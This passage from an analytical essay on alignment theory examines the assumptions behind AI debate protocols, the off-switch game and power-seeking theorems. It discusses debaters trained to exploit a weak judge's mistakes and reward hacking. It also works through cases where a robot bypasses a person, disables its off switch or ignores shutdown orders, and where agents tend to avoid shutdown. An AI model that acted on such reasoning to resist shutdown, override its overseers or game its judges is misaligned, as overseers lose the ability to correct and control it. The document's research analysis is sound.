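*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs computation proportional to T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't work because every step is written out and Bob can check them all.

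People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version in which human judgements are random. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

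This version needs a new assumption. If the probabilities of the human judgements all change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount, for some modest number K. Suppose a plan passes only if people approve all of its 1,000 steps. The plan always passes if they are certain to approve each step, but passes only 37 per cent of the time if they approve each step with a probability of 99.9 per cent. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement lowers the plan's chance of passing by 63 points, so K is above 600. The number of human judgements the debate needs grows with K², so checking all 1,000 steps would take fewer human judgements than holding the debate.

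A fixed number can also be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, although a more careful proof could probably reduce this greatly.

Two further assumptions affect which questions debate can handle. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately, and Alice must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second assumption is restrictive. Even when an AI system can check its own reasoning quickly, the version that people could check may be too long for it to write. A computer can write out the million leaves of a binary tree of depth 20, but a tree of depth 60 has more than 10^18 leaves. The debaters in the 2018 proposal could handle such a tree because they explored only one path through it.

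### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to splitting questions into parts. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim until they reach one the judge can check.

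Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice earns a large reward only by identifying a large error in his estimates, and she does not know which estimate contains one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from profiting on average and requires only a limited multiple of her computing power. They also proved that an honest Alice can secure a reward, but only if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable.

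An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. It takes 17 errors among those 66 to overturn the claim, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies support it, one error is enough and ρ is 50. In many mathematical proofs every step must be right, so a proof of this kind with 99 steps has a ρ of 99.

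If Alice is right but can offer only an unstable argument, she loses. People then miss a true answer without accepting a false one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's present co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

The theorem is useful only for small splits, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. So it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

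The theorem also requires nearly optimal play. Suppose that ρ is 4, there are three rounds of splitting, and people want a guarantee of at least 95 per cent correct answers. Each side's reward must then be within about 0.00004 of the best it could get, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both conditions on Alice's argument must also hold for all but about four questions in 100,000.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support her, and says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17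 of the 66. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim.

With three levels of such splits, the tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves, nearly as many as a binary tree of depth 20. Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch a lying Alice 99 per cent of the time. If both branches of every split in the binary tree must be right, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed chance is only 1 in 2^20, so stability matters much more than the size of the argument.

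This protocol protects people on every question rather than on average, and each side's best strategy is to play honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do substantially better under the usual assumption that human judgement is a black box, which the honest side and the judge can learn about only by asking what a person would say about particular questions. To find a flaw reliably in an argument with d levels, they need a number of such questions roughly proportional to ρ^d. Theorists who want debate to handle less stable arguments will have to assume more about how people judge.

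### Judges who make mistakes

Apart from the 2023 version with random judgements, these theorems all assume that the judge's answer about a small step is true. If the judge is wrong about one leaf in 10,000, a binary tree of depth 20 has about 100 misjudged leaves. A dishonest Bob who can find one of them can steer the debate there and defeat an honest Alice. Random judgements do not solve this, because the theorem still assumes that the typical human answer is right. In the two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the largest disagreement about any single step was between about 100 and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

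The earliest experiment tested whether a weak and fallible judge could benefit from nearly optimal play. Irving and colleagues trained a judge program to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance. The debaters examined thousands of possible continuations before each move. However, this was an easy setting for honesty because they could not lie about a pixel.

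By 2024, researchers were using language models to test whether a weaker judge can make good use of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters lacked this advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Whether debate helped therefore depended on why the judge was weaker.

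Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments on whether judges can overcome false beliefs, with 507 human participants in all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it.

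| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The improvement for individual people is encouraging, but they were still wrong about two times in five. They also judged a whole debate rather than one small step, so this is not the error rate that the theorems depend on. In panels of similar AI judges that discussed the case, a minority that began with the right answer gave way more often than a minority that began with the wrong one. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

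In those experiments nobody trained the debaters to win, and that training is what the assumption of optimal play stands for. Carro and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that debate leads to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers intended) than ordinary training on feedback from an AI model. Under one set of its instructions, the judge must reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, since the debater might have invented the result.

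*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether weaker judges identify correct answers more accurately after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing only the answer. It uses problems whose answers researchers can verify, which is a sensible place to start, but people would most need debate for questions whose answers nobody can verify.

### Removing an assumption or exchanging it

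| Result | What it no longer assumes | What it assumes instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | An honest side with unlimited computing power | An argument that Alice can write out and people could check in full, and debaters who predict human judgements accurately |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A fully written argument, and a Bob who can find the flaw | A stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer, and training that finds nearly optimal play |
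| Li and colleagues (2026) | Protection only on average, and a Bob fitted to Alice's strategy | The same kind of stable argument |

Theorists have removed the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power, but in exchange their theorems cover fewer questions. A reader can detect such an exchange by checking whether the new theorem still applies to everything the old one covered. The newer theorems exclude questions with no stable argument that the debaters could find, while the 2018 result includes them because it covers all of PSPACE.

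Replacing the assumption of unlimited computing power with one of stability can still be progress, because no machine has unlimited computing power but some arguments are stable. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob checks for stability in every round. A claim that rests on many independent drug trials may well pass, while a long mathematical proof probably won't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead have a computer verify the mathematical parts. Another drawback of relying on stability is that the number of debates grows with ρ^d. Luo and Chua would call this intra-model de-idealization, because one can vary ρ and see how much it matters.

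Replacing one assumption with another is worse when nobody can check the new one. Researchers can test whether debaters predict human answers correctly on a sample of questions, but a dishonest debater would look for questions where those predictions are wrong. Similarly, a proof that a good Bob exists is of little use if training doesn't find him.

Newer results are not reliably more realistic than older ones. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to read only a tiny part of a debate, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. This would save a great deal of human time. But the result covers a class of problems at least as large as PSPACE, so it again assumes debaters far more powerful than any real machine.

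The assumption that the judge makes no errors has lasted longest. Irving and colleagues listed it among the simplifications to refine in 2018, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left systematic mistakes as an open problem in 2023. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 in which such mistakes let dishonest debaters win, though diverse juries may reduce the risk. Until theorists can say how many such mistakes a debate can tolerate, the proofs apply only to questions on which people can reliably judge the small steps.

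## Checking a claim to have isolated the main cause in the off-switch game and power-seeking theorems

Theorists who study AIXI and debate mostly treat the distortions in their models as temporary. A minimalist idealizer must instead show three things: her result disappears without the core factor, it holds when the other assumptions change, and real systems have the core factor. The off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems, both well known in alignment theory, can be checked this way. Both concern whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

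The off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems both address the worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee robot with no fear of death could still resist being switched off because it had worked out that it can't deliver coffee without power.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

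Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a way to remove a robot's incentive to disable its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her is U. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to her by proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

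Suppose she knows U and chooses perfectly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either for every possible value of U, which makes it at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

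If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than acting, because the human vetoes harmful actions, and strictly better than switching itself off, because she approves good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the prisoner's dilemma. They mean the game to stand in for situations that involve many people and machines, deception, and physical coercion. They write that they expect its core insights to generalize, which is a minimalist claim. They credit the result to the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants and to the person being at least somewhat rational.

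### Taking the core factors away

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. If p is 0.6, acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Deferring therefore yields

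0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring yields 10(p − e), acting yields 10(2p − 1) and switching off yields 0, so the robot defers only if e is below both p and 1 − p. When p is 0.6, for example, acting yields 2, and deferring yields more than that only if e is below 0.4.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
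| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

In the last row, the robot has no uncertainty left, so it gains nothing by deferring and loses something if the person could ever be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any action whose value the robot is sure it knows.

"The Off-Switch Game" also removes the other factor by letting the person choose at random. Suppose she allows 70 per cent of proposals, whether they are good or bad. With p at 0.6, deferring yields 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than the 2 that the robot gets by acting. Her decision contains no information about U, so the robot has no reason to defer to it. Removing either factor removes the robot's incentive to defer, so the game passes the first minimalist test.

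Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and one version of the game models this. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is σ²S − |μ|C, where S measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is very unsure defers even to a fairly poor judge, while one with a strong opinion defers only to a good one. People sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

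A robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants will defer more often but be less useful, so designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### Changing the other assumptions

Later researchers varied the rest of the model. They didn't all describe their work as robustness analysis, but it serves that purpose.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the off-switch game's single decision with a series of orders, from which the robot learns what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that sometimes disobeys can serve her better than one that always obeys.

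That proof assumes that the robot has the right model of her. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong model. A robot that considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than it should have, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot that was missing relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient one. For example, suppose a robot knows the prices of three coffees but nothing about their taste, and assumes that its owner wants either the cheapest or the most expensive. She orders the middle-priced one because she likes it. Neither preference would make that the best choice, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and brings a different coffee.

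Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, it keeps obeying.

An error in the robot's values can be much worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the plan's possible values as 2 and 54. Such a robot carries out the plan even if she orders it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Her gains in the other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2 to her.

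The faulty robot is still uncertain whether the plan is worth 2 or 54, but it is sure that the plan is good, which puts it in the last row of the table above. Carey's robots assume that people make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, and even that small error rate is enough for the faulty robot to ignore the human. Deference therefore comes from uncertainty about whether an action is good or bad, and other uncertainty about human preferences does not help.

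Carey also tried forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders. This works as long as the robot can't avoid situations in which a human can give the order, but the faulty robot avoids them when it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down, so that it loses nothing by obeying, fails if avoiding the button brings it even a trivial gain. Carey's result is the most damaging of these for people who want an off switch as a safeguard against programming errors, because the incentive to defer depends on the code that might be wrong.

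### When the robot knows things that the human doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a perfectly rational human. In their main example, a robot has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows whether the code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

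| | Older code | Newer code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. The robot can do better by running older code without asking and asking only about newer code. She can then infer from a question that the code is newer, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

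This robot bypasses a perfectly rational person for her own benefit. If it could tell her which type of code it has, she could make every decision herself, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed.

Giving the person somewhat more information can make the robot defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the robot's best policy is to ask about both types of code. When she sees the whole number, its best policy is to run one type without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 1.33. Letting the robot send her a few more messages can also reduce how often it asks.

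Two further assumptions concern the utility lost by asking and the lack of alternatives. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results hold only if asking for human feedback loses no utility. In the table for p and e, a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.1 by asking a human who makes no mistakes, so it stops asking if the question reduces her utility by more than that.

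The robot must also have no better source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. With p = 0.6 again and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the robot could disable its switch, read her private messages and learn what she wants with a 5 per cent error rate, doing so would be worth 5.5. Its aim of learning what is good for her would then give it a reason to disable the switch.

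### Does a robot that values learning have to defer?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their theorem by comparing it to the classic result that an agent that maximizes expected utility can't expect to lose by learning something for free before it decides. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the comparison is weaker than it looks.

His example is an assistant called Rob, who can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers correctly, she says yes 90 per cent of the time. The booking is worth 45 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 40.5. But her answer might be misleading, because Rob misheard her or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. If this happens with probability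 ε, asking and doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

Rob still values information. He would never expect to lose by hearing her answer if he could then decide for himself. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring differs from learning what she thinks because it requires him to do what she says.

Rob should ignore an unreliable answer only if he has good reason to be nearly sure of the truth. In the example with p and e, suppose the action is actually good 60 per cent of the time and the person errs 5 per cent of the time, but Rob starts out 99 per cent sure that the action is good. He acts at once and gains 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5.5. Neth points out that the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down the right goal. He presumes that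 specifying the right initial beliefs about human preferences is just as hard, and once people can be wrong, Rob's deference depends on those beliefs.

Neth also questions whether AI systems would always value new information. Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent may also refuse it because it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. That doubt would be reasonable for a real machine, because exact updating often requires more computation than any computer can perform.

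### What survives of the off-switch result

The result does hold in some other frameworks. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates. A fully rational person still keeps control of the switch, but with a less rational person, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes the robot doesn't know the person's type and describes a similar balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

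In all these models, the robot compares the decision it expects from the person with the best one it could reach without her. This suggests a robust theorem that, other things equal, an agent that wants what is best for a person will leave her in control if it expects her decision to be better than any it could make without her. The theorem is close to common sense, but it helps us identify what can go wrong. The agent may be too sure of itself, the person may make too many mistakes, or the agent may know something she doesn't. Asking her may also be too burdensome, or the agent may have a better way to learn what she wants.

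The original summary, that uncertain robots defer, is too broad. The robot in the file example is uncertain but still bypasses the person. Uncertainty matters because it can make the person the better judge. The second minimalist test was worthwhile because it replaced the original summary with this narrower claim, which researchers have better reason to believe.

The third test is whether trained AI systems have this kind of uncertainty, and none of these papers establishes that they do. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to rules such as maximizing expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems have settled goals by default, but acknowledges rival views. Paul Christiano, for example, thinks training could make deference a stable trait by rewarding it and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown.

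If Christiano is right, a system might let people switch it off without being unsure about anything, so this behaviour would be no evidence for the off-switch game. A better test would vary how unsure a system is about a user's wishes and how reliable the user is. In the game with p and e, deference stops when e reaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. If a language model's deference roughly followed this pattern, without instructions on how to weigh uncertainty against reliability, the game's explanation would become much more credible.

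Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use their result to advise designers to build machines with an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives. This advice doesn't require existing systems to have the core factor. But it does require designers to be able to build it in, and Carey's faulty robot shows what happens if they get it slightly wrong.

### Power-seeking as a matter of counting

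The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain which goal it should pursue. In the power-seeking theorems, the agent may know its goal with certainty, but the theorist doesn't know which goal it will have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) examines what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have.

Turner and colleagues describe the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states connected by actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do on average over many reward functions, excluding the reward for the starting state.

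A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can go left to state A and stay there forever, or go right to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the reward at the junction doesn't matter. Suppose the four end states have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

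Now let A stand for shutdown. The agent avoids it three times out of four, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. If going right led to 999 end states, it would avoid shutdown 99.9 per cent of the time. Going right also gives the agent more power as defined. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can expect a reward of 0.5 if it is stuck in A and 0.75 if it can choose the best of three end states.

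An agent is equally likely to end up in A or B, with a chance of 1/4 for each. Shutdown (A) is special because an agent cannot leave it. An agent whose favourite state is D may pass through other states on the way, but it has to avoid A entirely. Turner and colleagues make the same point about Pac-Man, where an early death cuts the player off from thousands of other ways the game could end up. For most reward functions, not dying immediately is best in the long run, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

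"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent. It anticipates later work that drops the assumptions of optimality and full observability, as a Galilean idealizer would. But it also makes a minimalist claim, because it attributes the tendency to seek power to certain symmetries in the environment. In the small case, the symmetry is that the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus more.

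The result vanishes without the extra options on one side. If going right led only to B, each direction would be optimal half the time. The result also vanishes if the agent cares only about its next reward, because it then compares A with the junction, and each is equally likely to be worth more. The result therefore requires an agent with some concern for later rewards as well as more options on one side.

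### Changing the distribution of rewards

The figure of 3/4 assumes that no end state has a better chance of a high reward than any other. Other assumptions about the rewards give other answers in the same environment:

| Rewards of the end states | Chance that going right is optimal |
| --- | --- |
| All four independent, from the same distribution | 3/4 |
| B, C and D always have the same reward, independent of A's but from the same distribution | 1/2 |
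| A's reward lies between 0 and 2, and the others between 0 and 1, all independent and uniform | 3/8 |
| A's reward is always the highest | 0 |

In the second row, the agent has three options on the right but no reason to prefer one to another, so the extra options add no value. In the third row, A is always best when its reward is above 1, which happens half the time. When its reward is below 1, it is best one time in four. Going left is therefore optimal with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

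Turner and colleagues anticipated this, and their main theorems don't require rewards to be independent. The theorems concern what happens when any reward function's values are shuffled among the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. Reward distributions can be shuffled in the same way. In the third row, A has the wider range of rewards. If B, C or D has it instead, going right is optimal with probability 7/8. Three of the four arrangements therefore favour going right, so the theorem still holds.

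But this is true only as a count of arrangements. Designers don't choose a reward function by shuffling numbers, and according to a footnote in the original paper, some arrangements may be much more likely than others. If designers deliberately reward a machine for accepting shutdown, they have picked one of the six arrangements that favour going left, and the other 18 are irrelevant to their machine. Turner and colleagues answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. They may well be right, but counting arrangements doesn't establish that claim about engineering.

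The count also depends on how the theorist divides the world into states. If she treats three ways of shutting down as separate end states, there are three end states for shutting down and three for staying on, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. If she groups the three shutdown states together because their differences seem too small to count, she is assuming which differences an AI system's goals are likely to be about, and the theorem was supposed to need no such assumption.

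Turner and colleagues mostly describe tendencies, but their discussion includes a stronger claim: "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." An average-optimal agent gets the highest possible average reward in the long run. The quoted sentence turns a result about most arrangements of the rewards into a claim about how agents would generally behave, which follows only if the arrangements are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues are more careful about harm to people, and write that they don't yet formally understand whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

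### Imperfect agents and trained agents

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the assumption of optimal behaviour could be replaced with a much weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another.

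In the small case, suppose an agent picks the best end state 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. It then goes right with probability 0.3 if A is best and 0.9 otherwise. With independent rewards from the same distribution, its average probability of going right is 1/4 × 0.3 + 3/4 × 0.9 = 0.75, as before. Even an agent that always picks the worst end state goes right with probability 3/4.

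Optimality is therefore not a difference-maker. Neither is intelligence, at least in the small case, because the agent with the worst possible judgement avoids shutdown as often as the one with the best. This is a large and useful correction to a result that began as a theory of highly intelligent agents. Intelligence might still matter in the real world, though, because a more capable agent can bring about more outcomes.

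By then, Turner was stating the prediction more cautiously. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction applies only insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on. This is a substantial condition, because training uses rewards to adjust a system's behaviour, and a system trained this way doesn't necessarily have the goal of maximizing them.

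Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by assuming that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. This addresses the worry about shuffled rewards more directly than the earlier theorems do, because it considers only the goals that training leaves open instead of every conceivable goal.

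How well counting states predicts a trained agent's behaviour depends on what training has fixed. Suppose, in the small case, that training has fixed how much the agent values shutdown but has left the values of B, C and D independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent values shutdown at 0.5, going right is optimal unless B, C and D are all worth less than that, so the chance that going right is optimal is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If it values shutdown at 0.9, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. People who want to predict what a trained system will do therefore need to know how training shaped the value it places on shutdown, and they can't learn that by counting states.

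### How much can the theorems predict?

Philosophers have questioned both the power-seeking theorems and the idea behind them, that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Neth cites a critical discussion of it by Gallow, and Thorstad has examined the theorems at length.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws on Thorstad's discussion and is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but finds limits to what the thesis can predict. A theorem that relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The table of reward distributions illustrates how much assumptions about goals can matter, because the chance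 of going right falls from 3/4 to 0 while the environment stays the same.

The same paper argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. To see one possible reason, suppose that in the small case an agent at the junction could still go to A as well as to B, C or D. Going right would then be at least as good as going left for every possible reward function, and the theorist would no longer need any assumption about which goals are likely. An agent with nearly absolute power would be in nearly this position, because it could bring about nearly every outcome. With more ordinary kinds of power, gaining some options usually means giving up others or making some other sacrifice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals.

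The power-seeking theorems therefore pass the first minimalist test, because the tendency disappears when neither direction offers more than the other. They pass only part of the second, because the tendency remains when agents aren't assumed to be optimal, but not under every reasonable change to the distribution of goals. The robust result is that, other things equal, agents whose choices depend on outcomes will more often choose an action that keeps more outcomes open, provided their goals don't favour the outcomes that action rules out.

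The third test is easier to apply to the environment than to the goals. Real environments do contain something like the junction, because a machine that people have switched off can do less than one that is running. It is less clear whether training produces goals that are spread over outcomes even roughly as the theorems assume. Researchers could study this by training many systems in slightly different ways, putting each in a new situation where it can avoid shutdown, and recording how many do. If the fraction rose with the number of outcomes that shutdown rules out, as in the small case, that would be evidence that the theorems describe trained systems. If it depended mainly on how training had treated shutdown, the number of outcomes would not be the main cause.

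## Checking the use of several incompatible models

When alignment researchers can't agree on one model of AI systems, they sometimes say that the field needs several. This may be a sound policy or just a polite way of saying that they disagree. To tell which, we need to know what several models are supposed to provide that one good model could not.

### Why one model may not be enough

Levins thought that ecologists want models that are general, realistic and precise, but that no manageable model can maximize all three. Fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring a few quantities for particular species to make exact short-term predictions. Physicists who moved into ecology gave up realism, writing exact equations for whole classes of species and hoping that many of the errors would cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models often specified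 only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

Alignment work divides in much the same way. The power-seeking theorems cover a vast range of agents and yield exact probabilities, but few of those agents resemble anything people have built. An experiment on one language model is realistic and yields exact percentages, but the next model may behave differently. Researchers also describe language models loosely, for example as actors playing a part. These descriptions apply to many real systems, but nobody can calculate much from them.

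Orzack and Sober objected that modellers can't always vary generality, realism and precision independently, so the tradeoff isn't necessary. For example, the equation for a population with a ceiling K includes growth without a ceiling as the special case in which K is infinite. The equation with the ceiling is more general, usually more realistic, and just as precise. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins, whose tradeoff came from the complexity of living systems and the severe limitations of the people studying them. Levins had replied in 1993 that his three strategies were only tendencies and that the idea of a tradeoff was what mattered. On this reading, he can welcome any improvement that sacrifices nothing, and the tradeoff begins when a modeller reaches the limits of what she can measure, compute or understand.

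Levins also distinguished three ways models can work together. Nested models form a hierarchy, in which each one interprets quantities that the model above it takes as given. Complementary models deal with different aspects of a problem. Alternative models deal with the same phenomenon, and a result that follows from all of them is a robust theorem. An alignment researcher might use one model to decide which training data to avoid and another to decide how closely to watch a system that runs unattended for a week, and those two models needn't agree about anything. But if she argues that AI systems will probably resist shutdown because three models imply it, she is using the models' agreement as evidence.

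### Is it a kind of idealization at all?

In a climate ensemble, researchers run many models of the global climate and compare the results. Walmsley argues that Weisberg's category mischaracterizes this practice and shouldn't count as a kind of idealization. The history of the ensembles supports him. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, discuss the criticism that nobody designed the ensembles to sample the range of uncertainty. An ensemble contains the best models available at the time from the research centres willing to take part, and each centre had tried to make its own projections as accurate as possible. By the time scientists saw what they could do with so many models, it was too late to build an ensemble with the right properties. So the distortions were already in the models before anyone collected the results, and the centres hadn't introduced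 them in order to have several models.

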